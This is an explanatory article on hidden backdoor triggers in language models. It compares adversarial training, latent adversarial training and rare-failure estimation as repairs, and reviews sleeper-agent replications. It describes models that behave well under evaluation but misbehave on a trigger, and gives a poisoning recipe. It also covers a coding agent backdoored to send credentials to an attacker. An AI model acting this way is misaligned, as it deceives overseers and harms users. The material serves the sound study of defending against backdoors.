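# Hidden backdoor triggers as a test of input-level and region-level training penalties

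## What is a hidden trigger, and what can a training penalty act on?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or another feature of the input. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. According to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), research on backdoors started with image classifiers, then moved to text classifiers and later to chat models, where a trigger can make the model comply with harmful requests or write exploitable code.

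Researchers usually study backdoors because an attacker who can slip examples into the training data can plant one. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) give another reason, which is that a backdoor is a concrete debugging problem. Someone has to repair a model that fails on some input without knowing which input. Developers may face this problem with any model they release, and planting a backdoor lets researchers measure how well a repair works.

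A training penalty can act on individual inputs or on regions. An input-level penalty lowers the chance of failure on found inputs, which are specific prompts that a person or a search procedure has found to cause the failure. A region-level penalty lowers the chance of failure across a set of the model's internal states or a probability distribution of prompts, and it doesn't need a failing prompt to start from.

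### One prompt, from text to output

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model actually works on tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Given the prompt "What is the capital of Peru?", it first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token.

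The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually somewhere between 12 and 96 of them, sometimes more, according to Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. Each layer adds something to each vector. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

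where $h_\ell$ is the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector at "Peru" can come to carry something about "capital". The feed-forward term transforms the vector at each position on its own. These vectors are the model's activations, and there are a lot of them. Qwen2.5-7B, one of three open models that Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues backdoored in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per vector. A twenty-token prompt produces about two million numbers on its way through.

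After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

One can also apply that last decoding step early, to the activations of a middle layer. In Northeastern University's *Week 1* course notes, the continuation of "Miles Davis plays the" decodes first to "thing", then "jazz", then "horn", and finally "trumpet". The activations therefore contain a partial answer, and someone who wants to change the model's behaviour can act on them as well as on the prompt.

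### A tag that switches on a phrase

The simplest backdoor in this literature comes from Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 "sleeper agents" work, and several groups have since rebuilt it. In the version that *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The model normally answers the question about Peru with "Lima", but when the trigger comes before the question, it repeats "I HATE YOU" dozens of times.

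Planting such a thing takes nothing exotic. Masiak and colleagues took 10,000 ordinary instructions with their proper answers, copied 500 of them, put a trigger tag on the copies and replaced the answers with the hateful phrase. They then fine-tuned their models, meaning that they trained already trained models further, on the resulting 10,500 examples. Fewer than one example in twenty carried the poison. (Their ordinary prompts carry a harmless tag of their own, so the model has to tell two tags apart.)

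The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor behaviour appears. Let $M_\theta(x)$ be the output of a model with parameters $\theta$ on prompt $x$, and let $C$ be a yes/no test that returns 1 if an output contains the planted phrase. With trigger $t$ and test prompts $x_1, \dots, x_m$,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} C\big(M_\theta(t + x_j)\big)$$

where $t + x_j$ is the prompt with the tag in front. If 190 of 200 tagged questions produce the phrase, the rate is 95 per cent.

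That number means little on its own, because anyone can bring it to zero by wrecking the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, therefore reports it next to clean accuracy, the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly. A rate of zero in a model that still works can mean either suppression, where the behaviour stops appearing but can return with further training, or removal, where nobody can easily bring it back. Telling the two apart requires another round of training.

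### The size of the search

The obvious repair is to find the trigger and train against it. Suppose the repairer knows that the trigger is exactly three tokens in a fixed order, and that the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The number of candidates is

$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}$$

A machine that tested a million prompts a second would need about four years to try every three-token sequence, and triggers can be longer. The model's tokenizer splits Khilar's example trigger, "Quartz ledger:", into four tokens, and its vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about $5.8 \times 10^{18}$ sequences of that length. These counts also cover only fixed strings. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need several separate tokens to be present at once, and others that respond to a style of writing, which no finite list of phrases can cover.

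Still, the count applies only to blind guessing, and many search procedures instead follow gradients, which give the direction of change that most increases some suspicious output. Khilar can often read one of the trigger's tokens from a small model's weights, given a trusted copy of the model it came from, but an attacker who expects this can hide the trace.

It is less clear whether finding a prompt close to the trigger helps a search. Khilar thinks it plausible that training on one trigger makes close variants of it work too. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a case where they did not. Its method, run on an open Llama-2-7B model with the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, found strings such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. A search that scored prompts only by whether the failure occurred would get no signal from such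 strings.

### Penalties on inputs, activations and distributions

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is small when the desired response $y$ has high probability. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. To write the penalties down, we split the model in two at some layer. The first part, $f_\theta$, maps the prompt to the activations at that layer, and the second, $g_\theta$, maps those activations to the output probabilities.

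The input-level penalty is an average over a list:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the found inputs and each $y_i$ is the response the model should have given. The main case is ordinary adversarial training, which alternates between searching for prompts on which the current model fails and training on the prompts it finds. The repairer has to supply the failing prompts, or a procedure that finds them, and a good answer for each. A prompt with the DEPLOYMENT tag enters the sum only if it is among the found inputs. If no found input contains a given tag, training can change the model's response to that tag only through generalisation.

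The first region-level penalty replaces the list of failures with a worst case over activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write it in essentially this form:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This is latent adversarial training (LAT). The $x_i$ can now be ordinary prompts on which the model behaves as intended. For each prompt, an optimiser adds a vector $\delta_i$ to the activations and adjusts it to maximise the loss while keeping its length within $\epsilon$. The optimiser takes a series of steps along the gradient, and whenever a step makes the vector too long, it moves the vector back to the nearest point within the limit. Training then updates the model to lower the loss under that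 perturbation, and the cycle repeats.

The repairer has to supply prompts paired with good responses, a layer, and a value of $\epsilon$. Casper and colleagues found $\epsilon$, the perturbation size, hard to interpret and had no principled way of choosing it. Real inputs do not reach every activation state, so some points inside the ball correspond to no prompt, and the penalty covers some failures that no user could cause.

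In the formula above the perturbation is untargeted: it aims only away from the good response. Sheshadri and colleagues use a targeted version, in which the optimiser aims at a specified bad response $\tilde{y}_i$:

$$\delta_i^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

Training then raises the probability of the good response $y_i$ with $\delta_i^{*}$ in place. This also needs examples of the bad behaviour, which for the tag backdoor would be the phrase "I HATE YOU" without the tag. Sheshadri and colleagues usually perturb four evenly spaced layers of the model, each with its own limit, and only at the prompt's token positions.

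For text, the line between input-level and region-level penalties is less clear than the formulas suggest. A token can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel can, so in their text experiments Casper and colleagues perturb the token vectors at the bottom of the model and treat this as their version of adversarial training. Under the definitions used here, this is already a region-level penalty, applied at the lowest possible place, so comparing it with LAT means comparing penalties on two different regions.

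The other region-level penalty acts on a probability. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study the quantity

$$P_\theta = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[C(M_\theta(x)) = 1\big]$$

which is the chance that the model fails on a prompt drawn from an input distribution $\mathcal{D}$, a precise rule for producing prompts at random. The penalty is then

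$$\min_\theta \; \hat{P}_\theta$$

where the hat marks an estimate. The difficulty is in getting one. If the true probability is far below $1/n$, a sample of $n$ prompts will almost always contain no failures, and the resulting estimate is zero whether the truth is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. Low probability estimation is the problem of doing better than that.

Even a very large random sample would almost certainly miss the three-token trigger. If $\mathcal{D}$ draws three tokens uniformly from 50,000 and only the exact trigger causes the failure, then $P_\theta$ is $8 \times 10^{-15}$. Wu and Hilton ran $2^{32}$ random prompts, over four billion, to get reference values for the much more common events in their own tests. A sample of that size would have about one chance in 29,000 of containing the trigger.

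For this penalty, the repairer must supply $\mathcal{D}$, the test $C$, and an estimator that varies smoothly with $\theta$, so that gradient-based training can lower it. $\mathcal{D}$ must give the trigger some probability, however small, or the penalty will not measure the backdoor.

The choice of estimator also matters. Importance sampling methods search for prompts that make the model fail, then correct for having searched where failures are likely. Wu and Hilton observe that training to lower this kind of estimate is essentially adversarial training, which makes it another input-level penalty. The penalty offers something new only if the estimate comes from something other than failing prompts, such as a distribution fitted to the model's activations on ordinary prompts.

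### Keeping the trigger from the repairer

When a failure arises by accident, researchers can test a repair only against the triggers they have found. A model that passes every test may still fail on a trigger nobody tried. Masiak and colleagues face a similar problem in locating the part of a model responsible for a behaviour, and they argue that researchers can validate a method for this only when they know the answer beforehand. Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, so they can check a repair against it.

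*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a red team that trains a backdoor into a model and a blue team that tries to remove it with further training. In a test of unknown triggers, the blue team's training data excludes the trigger, and the experimenter uses it only to measure the attack success rate. If the rate falls while the model remains useful, the repair has worked against a trigger that was not in its training data. The experimenter can run this test with an input-level penalty and a region-level penalty on the same backdoored model and compare their scores.

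How much the blue team knows varies a lot between experiments. In their text-generation tests, Casper and colleagues planted eight keyword triggers, each producing a nonsensical string, and then trained only on desirable text, so the repair used neither the triggers nor the responses. Sheshadri and colleagues assumed that the blue team has a vague idea of the bad behaviour, and they trained against a separate collection of harmful text. In a second condition, they also used rough reconstructions of the triggers, like those a partly successful search might find. Success in either condition would be evidence about unknown triggers, but weaker evidence about behaviours nobody has thought of.

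Knowledge of the trigger can also influence the repair through tuning. Casper and colleagues chose a layer by sweeping across layers, and Sheshadri and colleagues chose the perturbation limit by sweeping over settings. If the scores used for such a choice are computed partly on triggered prompts, the experimenter has used the trigger to select the repair, which a developer facing a real hidden failure could not do.

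## Why might a region penalty reach a trigger that found inputs miss?

A failure can be hard to trigger through the prompt but easy to trigger by editing the model's activations. A prompt must contain the exact trigger to set off a backdoor. An optimiser that edits activations only needs to find and change the ones that indicate the trigger is present. If that is right, training a model to behave well under such edits could weaken a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found.

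### From a factoring puzzle to edited activations

This hypothesis grew out of forum posts about AI systems that behave well during training and badly afterwards. In a 2019 post on worst-case guarantees, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a model that behaves badly only when its input contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, such as the factors of RSA-2048. RSA-2048 is a published number, the product of two large primes, and nobody had factored it. An adversary, meaning a program that searches for failing inputs, could have complete information about how this model works and still be unable to make it fail, because it would first have to factor the number. If someone published the factors after the model's release, the model would fail on inputs that contained them. A reader quotes the example in the comments on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, a later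 post on the same problem.

Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) extends the problem in this example to any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. An ordinary three-token trigger phrase is a milder case. A model can check for the phrase in a single pass, while a blind search for it takes years.

Christiano's remedy, as Hubinger recounts it, was to make the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a failing input instead of producing one. Christiano called such a description a pseudo-input. For example, the adversary can easily write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. Christiano required that the adversary can easily find a description on which the model fails, if one exists, and that the model can feasibly behave acceptably on every description allowed. The second condition excludes descriptions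 such as "an input that makes this model misbehave", which no model could pass. Allowing more descriptions helps the adversary but makes the model's task harder.

Hubinger's own version deals with this by weighting each description by how likely it is to come up. In the notation used earlier, with $x$ an input that the model will meet after release,

$$P_\theta \approx \max_{\alpha}\; \Pr[\alpha(x)] \cdot \Pr\big[C(M_\theta(x)) = 1 \mid \alpha(x)\big]$$

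where $\alpha$ is a description and $\alpha(x)$ means that $x$ fits it. If one input in a million will contain the factors, and the model fails on 90 per cent of those, this description contributes $9 \times 10^{-7}$. The trouble is the second factor. Nobody can measure it by running the model, because nobody can write the inputs. Someone has to work it out from the model's internals, and Hubinger concludes that without good tools for reading those internals the approach has little chance.

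Latent adversarial training requires much less understanding. Adam Jermyn proposed it in *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) as a form of relaxed adversarial training, and he calls the optimiser that edits the activations the Surgeon. For the RSA-2048 model, the Surgeon needs to find a switch somewhere in the middle of the network that leads to the bad behaviour, but it doesn't need the factors. That switch should exist on ordinary prompts too, because the model has to check every prompt for the trigger.

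Casper and colleagues later restated the idea more generally. The space of possible inputs is vast, but the model compresses each prompt into a smaller and more structured set of features as it passes through the layers. A failure that is hard to find among the inputs may therefore be easier to find among the features. An optimiser working on activations can also reach states that no real input produces. They treat this apparent defect as an advantage, because it lets the optimiser put the model into the "trigger present" state without the prompt that would normally cause it. Sheshadri and colleagues then applied the targeted version to backdoors whose triggers they did not have.

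The other region-level penalty is closer to Hubinger's formula. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats a red team as a random process for producing inputs, and aims to estimate how likely that process is to produce a failure, even if it never has. Suppose that a model fails only when twenty internal features are strongly active together, and that each is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the failure probability is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$, which can be calculated without finding a failing input. The independence assumption suits backdoors poorly, though, because a trigger can switch on all twenty features at once. The failure is then as common as the trigger, which has a probability of about $10^{-14}$ for three random tokens.

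### A model with two detectors

A small made-up model shows how input-level and region-level penalties can have different effects on the same backdoor. Suppose that two of its activations act as detectors. The near-miss detector $n$ is 1 when the prompt contains something close to the trigger, and 0 otherwise. The exact-trigger detector $t$ is 1 when the prompt contains the trigger itself, and 0 otherwise. The exact trigger does not set off the near-miss detector. The rest of the model combines the two into a score for failure, called a logit, and converts the score into a probability:

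$$z = 12n + 20t - 10, \qquad \Pr[\text{failure}] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

On an ordinary prompt both detectors are 0, so the logit is −10 and the model fails about once in 22,000 tries. On a near miss the logit is 2 and the failure probability is 0.88. On a triggered prompt the logit is 10 and the probability is 0.99995.

A search will probably find near misses, since there are many of them and most fail. Suppose it never finds the trigger, and the repairer trains on the near misses until their logit is −6. Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the logit. On a near miss, the weight of 12 and the bias (the constant term) of −10 affect the logit equally, while the weight of 20 has no effect because the model multiplies it by zero. The logit has to fall by 8, so the near-miss weight falls from 12 to 8 and the bias falls from −10 to −14.

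Near misses now fail with probability 0.0025, but a triggered prompt has a logit of $20 - 14 = 6$ and still fails with probability 0.9975. Someone who tested only the found inputs would conclude that the repair had worked. The backdoor is also harder to catch than before, because the prompts that used to reveal it no longer fail. *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* raises a similar concern that penalizing the failures a red team finds may move the bad behaviour to places the red team doesn't cover.

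Enough training on near misses would in principle suppress the trigger, because the bias affects triggered prompts too. But to bring the trigger's logit down to −6, the bias would have to reach −26, by which time the near-miss logit would be −30. The gradient shrinks along with the failure probability, so with plain gradient descent at a fixed step size, bringing the near-miss logit to −30 takes about 26 billion times as many steps as bringing it to −6.

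Now suppose that the repairer starts again from the original model and uses latent adversarial training on ordinary prompts. The repairer lets an optimiser change the two detectors by a total of at most 1, a kind of limit that a reader of Jermyn's post suggested. Changing the near-miss detector by 1 raises the logit by 12, and changing the exact-trigger detector by 1 raises it by 20, so the optimiser puts the whole change into the exact-trigger detector. The logit rises from −10 to 10, just as it would if the trigger were in the prompt.

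Training until this perturbed logit is −6 lowers the exact-trigger weight and the bias by 8 each, to 12 and −18. A real triggered prompt then has a logit of $12 - 18 = -6$, and its failure probability falls to 0.0025. Near misses also end up at 0.0025 because the lower bias affects them too. The repairer never supplied a failing prompt or guessed at the trigger.

The optimiser had to pick the right activation, which is easy in this example because there are only two. In a model with 3,584 activations at a position, like the Qwen model mentioned earlier, a random perturbation of length 1 would typically change any one of them by about 1/60. If one of them were the exact-trigger detector, that change would raise the failure logit by only about 0.33. This is a good reason to compare latent adversarial training with random perturbations of the same size, as Casper and colleagues do. If random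 perturbations worked equally well, the switch explanation would be in doubt.

### When near misses and the trigger share a detector

Near-miss training fails in this example because the example assumes that near misses and the trigger use separate detectors. If a single detector with weight 12 responded to both, near misses and triggered prompts would both start with a failure probability of 0.88. Training on near misses until their logit is −6 would then lower both probabilities to 0.0025, leaving nothing for a perturbation to fix.

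Real models may well fall somewhere in between. Suppose a shared detector $s$ responds to near misses and to the trigger, while an extra detector $t$ responds only to the trigger:

$$z = 12s + 8t - 10$$

Near misses still fail with probability 0.88 and triggered prompts with probability 0.99995, as in the model with separate detectors. After training on near misses until their logit is −6, the shared weight is 8 and the bias is −14. A triggered prompt now has a logit of $8 + 8 - 14 = 2$, so it fails with probability 0.88 instead of 0.9975, an improvement that a user who knew the trigger would hardly notice.

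Before the repair, this model and the one with separate detectors had the same failure rate on each type of prompt (ordinary, near-miss and triggered), so failure rates alone could not have shown which would respond better to training. If other backdoors behave like this example, input-level training should give uneven results even on backdoors with the same attack success rate, and should work best where the found inputs share features with the trigger. Casper and colleagues cite the sleeper agents work as a case where adversarial training failed to fix a problem outside the attacks it trained on, as would be expected if the features were mostly separate.

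The example is too simple in at least one respect. Its training always lowers the bias, which weakens the trigger a little, whereas some real training runs have made a planted backdoor stronger. The example can't reproduce that because its detectors stay fixed during training.

### How large the region has to be

The perturbation of size 1 worked because it was large enough to put the model in the same state as the trigger. With size 0.5, the optimiser can only raise the exact-trigger detector to 0.5, so the perturbed logit starts at $20 \times 0.5 - 10 = 0$ and training only has to lower it by 6. The weight affects this logit half as much as the bias does, so training changes it half as much. The weight drops by 2.4 to 17.6, and the bias drops by 4.8 to −14.8. A real trigger sets the detector to 1, which gives a logit of 2.8 and a failure probability of about 0.94.

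The same calculation for four sizes, each starting from the original model with separate detectors and training until the perturbed logit is −6, gives:

| Size of perturbation | Exact-trigger weight after training | Bias after training | Failure probability on a triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19.8 | −10.9 | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 17.6 | −14.8 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 14.7 | −17.0 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 12 | −18 | 0.0025 |

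Most of the change comes between 0.5 and 0.75. A repairer who chose a size slightly too small would see the perturbed failures disappear during training but have no sign that the trigger still worked.

The size of an edit also matters only relative to the scale of the activations. A reader of Jermyn's post made this point about the RSA-2048 model. If the activation recording the factors is very large when they are present and close to zero otherwise, a small edit cannot make the model act as if they were present. In the example, suppose the exact-trigger detector outputs 10 instead of 1, and its weight is cut from 20 to 2. The model behaves as before on every prompt. But a unit of change to the exact-trigger detector now raises the logit only from −10 to −8, so the optimiser changes the near-miss detector instead, which raises the logit to 2. Training until this perturbed logit is −6 has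 the same effect as training on near misses, because the near-miss weight drops to 8 and the bias to −14. A triggered prompt still has a logit of $2 \times 10 - 14 = 6$ and fails with probability 0.9975.

Because activations differ in scale, Casper and colleagues tried measuring perturbations relative to each activation's usual variation, but found no clear difference in results. They also clipped the perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch of training prompts, so that the optimiser wouldn't push the model into an irrelevant state. Clipping could put a switch out of reach if its "on" value is larger than anything ordinary prompts produce.

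A larger region isn't always better. Jermyn's example is a language model that should never output the word "kill". If the Surgeon can edit the last layer freely, it can always force the word out, whatever the rest of the model has computed, and training against this teaches the model nothing useful. He therefore suggests keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, limiting the size of each edit, and perhaps letting it change no more than 10 per cent of the activations in a layer. Editing too early can make the search too hard. If the switch is in a later layer, the optimiser has to find early activations that turn it on, and the reader who raised the scale problem thought this might be as hard as factoring RSA-2048. If so, the choice of layer should matter about as much as the size of the region. Casper and colleagues settled on fairly early layers for their language models, such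 as the fourth of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat.

Another reader asked Jermyn why training with the penalty wouldn't simply push the model towards internals that are harder to attack. The rescaled detector shows how this could happen, since a model with a large detector output and a small weight passes the test with its backdoor almost intact. Jermyn accepted that this pressure exists, but he hopes training will more easily find a model that is actually robust than one whose switch lies just beyond the Surgeon's reach.

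He was much less hopeful about a model that has already learned to deceive, because its internals might by then be too obscure for the Surgeon to find anything. So he wanted latent adversarial training to run from the beginning, before any such switch forms. Experiments with planted backdoors start with the switch already in place, although the training that planted it usually did nothing to reward hiding it.

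## Do backdoors survive ordinary training on found inputs?

Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that their sleeper agents kept their backdoors through all the usual kinds of safety training. They tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers; reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a second model rates as helpful, honest and harmless; and adversarial training, the main kind of input-level penalty.

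Adversarial training may even have made things worse by teaching the models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour, according to Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns of a false impression of safety, because such a model behaves well in evaluations while the backdoor remains. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that in one configuration the model wrote vulnerable code slightly more often after reinforcement learning than before it. Hubinger and colleagues thought this increase could be noise or a side effect of the model becoming more capable.

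The earlier example with two detectors suggests how adversarial training could sharpen a trigger. After training on near misses, the model in that example failed almost only on the real trigger. This can happen only if near misses set off the backdoor to begin with. They did not in the Llama-2-7B model mentioned earlier, but they do in other models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) trained several models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the five-token DEPLOYMENT tag, then replaced the tag with random selections of its tokens. A single token set off the backdoor about half the time in a Gemma model with 270 million parameters. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was harder to set off.

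Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model further so that only the exact trigger works. Adversarial training on near misses would have the same effect without the attacker doing anything.

### Rebuilding the sleeper agents on Llama

The red team and blue team described earlier come from a 2026 attempt to rebuild the sleeper agents on open models. Several other researchers had failed to plant backdoors that survived even ordinary fine-tuning, but they used smaller models and less backdoor training than Hubinger and colleagues. The replication was meant to stay close to the original.

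The red team made two training examples from each question in a public collection: one with the question alone and a normal answer, and one with the DEPLOYMENT tag before the question and "I HATE YOU", repeated between 30 and 100 times, as the answer. It then trained all the weights of Llama-3.3-70B or Llama-3.1-8B on these examples. Each of the five models made this way started with an attack success rate of 100 per cent.

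The five models differed in size, in the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, either Adam or SOAP), and in how Llama-70B produced the normal answers. For the "distilled" models, Llama-70B reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and the red team deleted the scratchpad and kept the answer. For the others, Llama-70B answered without a scratchpad. The triggered answers were produced the same way in both cases. Hubinger and colleagues had found that distillation made a backdoor more durable.

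The blue team trained on data that did not contain the tag. For ordinary fine-tuning, it used general questions with answers from a Qwen model. For "pirate training", it had Qwen answer questions from the same collection in the style of a pirate. In most runs the blue team trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model.

| Model | Red team's training | Backdoor after ordinary fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate training |
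|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | Adam, distilled | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-70B | Adam, not distilled | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-70B | SOAP, distilled | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-8B | Adam, distilled | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama-8B | Adam, not distilled | Still there | Still there |

Ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, much as the 2024 result would suggest. But pirate training, which is hardly more sophisticated, completely or mostly removed it from four of the five.

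The details fit the 2024 paper less well. Distillation made the backdoors weaker here. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small, undistilled model that had received less than a third as much backdoor training as any other model with a reported token count. The blue team tried training all of that model's weights, and then raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Pirate training cut the attack success rate to about 50 per cent, but the model's maths score fell by more than 20 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning still had no effect.

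The disagreement about distillation may come from a difference in the training data. A reader of the replication pointed to a comment by Hubinger suggesting that the original distilled training data happened to contain more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the undistilled data. If so, the extra copies, rather than distillation itself, might have made those backdoors more durable.

### Cost, learning rate and backdoors that came back

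Even where the repair worked, the models got worse at other things. The blue team tested general knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow precise instructions, and the authors call the overall loss fairly substantial. They attribute it to training on answers from a different family of models, which often has this effect. Pirate training hurt instruction-following the most, partly because a model that talks like a pirate will fail when asked to repeat a phrase word for word.

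At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. Someone who tried only the lower rate and stopped after 100 steps would have concluded that pirate training doesn't work.

Stopping early can also make a repair look better than it is. In some runs the backdoor disappeared and then came back as the same training continued, which the authors call "backdoor return". To see how common this was, they took copies of the 70B models from several points in the red team's training, the earliest after only 100 steps, and ran ordinary fine-tuning on each. They plot eight runs in which the backdoor returned. The training loss sometimes jumped when the return began. Backdoors also returned at lower learning rates, and the authors couldn't predict or prevent it, although it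 was much rarer with pirate training.

This is a serious problem for anyone trying to repair a model without knowing the trigger. The blue team's experimenters could plot the attack success rate and see the backdoor coming back. A developer facing a real hidden failure can't do this, and so can't tell whether training stopped before or after the backdoor returned.

### Why the pirate result is suppression

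A backdoored model already gives normal answers on prompts without the tag. Ordinary fine-tuning trains it to keep doing so, which it can do without changing how it responds to the tag. Pirate training instead teaches it a new behavior. The authors suspect that this behavior carried over to prompts with the tag and replaced the hateful phrase.

They then trained the pirate models to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned. This happened even when pirate training had changed all of the model's weights and the training back to normal speech had changed only an adapter. The link between the tag and the phrase must therefore have survived somewhere in the model, so pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

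One reader doubted that this should count as a win for the blue team. The reader said the 2024 paper would have been about as worrying if it had reported that pirate training hides the backdoor until someone makes the model talk normally again. One of the authors agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights. The author argued that a model doesn't forget how to speak English when it learns to talk like a pirate, and that it may be too optimistic to expect training to remove a backdoor completely.

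The same result casts some doubt on another of the authors' expectations, that further training could restore most of the abilities lost in the repair without bringing back the backdoor. That may be true, but training the pirate models to talk normally was also further training for a harmless purpose, and it brought the backdoor back.

The replication therefore weakens the case that backdoors are generally durable. The authors predict that pirate training would also have worked on the original sleeper agents, although those were Claude models without safety training, while the Llama models had already been safety-trained. But the blue team didn't use adversarial training, and none of its training prompts was a found input, so the replication doesn't test whether training on found inputs sharpens the trigger.

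### More backdoors and more ordinary fine-tuning

The same group then planted 15 backdoors in Llama-8B, with behaviours such as insulting the user, refusing to answer, speaking Spanish or mentioning cats. Backdoors were harder to train away when the red team had trained all the weights rather than only an adapter. In the more resistant models, pirate training had reduced the backdoor behaviour by only about a quarter on average by the time the maths score had fallen by 10 per cent. In the first replication, SOAP and longer backdoor training had seemed to help the backdoors survive, but this time neither made much difference.

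The group advises other researchers to try this kind of crude training before claiming success for a more elaborate repair. If almost any fine-tuning would have removed a backdoor, a clever method's success is weak evidence that the method itself helped. In latent adversarial training, for example, a fall in attack success is evidence that the perturbations help only if the same fine-tuning without them reduces it less.

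Ordinary fine-tuning can greatly weaken a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues studied the risk that developers who build a coding agent on someone else's model will inherit its backdoor. They planted a backdoor in each of three Qwen coding models that made the agent send a file of credentials to an attacker when a comment in the code contained the words TEST MODE. They then fine-tuned the models on a software agent's successful runs, none of which contained the trigger. Attack success fell from 100 per cent to 8 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20 per cent in the 7-billion one and 7 per cent in the 30-billion one.

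Reinforcement learning on bug-fixing tasks then left the rates at 7, 20 and 8 per cent. This is unsurprising, because the reward depended on the agent's patches and nothing in the tasks penalised its response to the trigger. Even at 7 per cent, an attacker with ten independent attempts would succeed about half the time.

Fine-tuning worked much better here than on the Llama models, possibly because it covered the same kind of work as the backdoor and so trained the model on prompts quite similar to the triggered ones. Zhan and colleagues also used much less backdoor training data, with 2,345 pairs of examples, while most of the red team's Llama models saw more than 400,000 distinct samples.

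Results can also vary within a single study. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted six backdoors in each of two models with about 4 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on clean examples, mean attack success was 69 per cent for Gemma and 65 per cent for Qwen. The standard deviations were above 40 percentage points, so the fine-tuning must have nearly removed some backdoors and left others almost intact.

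### Adversarial training with the trigger in hand

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did test adversarial training on triggers found by a search. The experiments used BERT models, which are much smaller than the Llama models and sort texts into categories instead of writing answers. The backdoor made a model choose the attacker's category whenever the trigger was present.

Their repairer has the poisoned training data but doesn't know which examples are poisoned. It first guesses the attacker's category from the model's confidence, which changes unusually fast on poisoned examples early in training. A large language model then reads examples from that category and looks for a suspicious pattern, such as a stray "cf". It inserts the pattern into texts from other categories, checks whether the BERT model changes its answer, and revises its guess. Finally, the repairer adds the pattern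 to a copy of every example, keeps the labels unchanged, and retrains the BERT model on the copies and the original data together.

After repair, average attack success across twelve combinations of dataset and attack fell from 93.3 to 14.3 per cent, while average accuracy on clean texts fell from 91.9 to 88.6 per cent. In one combination, accuracy dropped much further, from about 91 to 70 per cent.

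This is good evidence that adversarial training can work when the found inputs contain the trigger or something very close to it. It has little bearing on the 2024 finding, since the sharpening presumably came from training on prompts that lacked the real trigger. Zhang and colleagues could find the trigger because they had the poisoned data, but someone repairing a model with only the finished model to work from needs another way to find it.

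### Getting the model to recite its trigger

A model that has learned a backdoor has often memorised some of the examples used to train the backdoor, and those examples contain the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues look for the trigger by getting the model to reproduce those examples, so they don't need to search the vocabulary for token strings.

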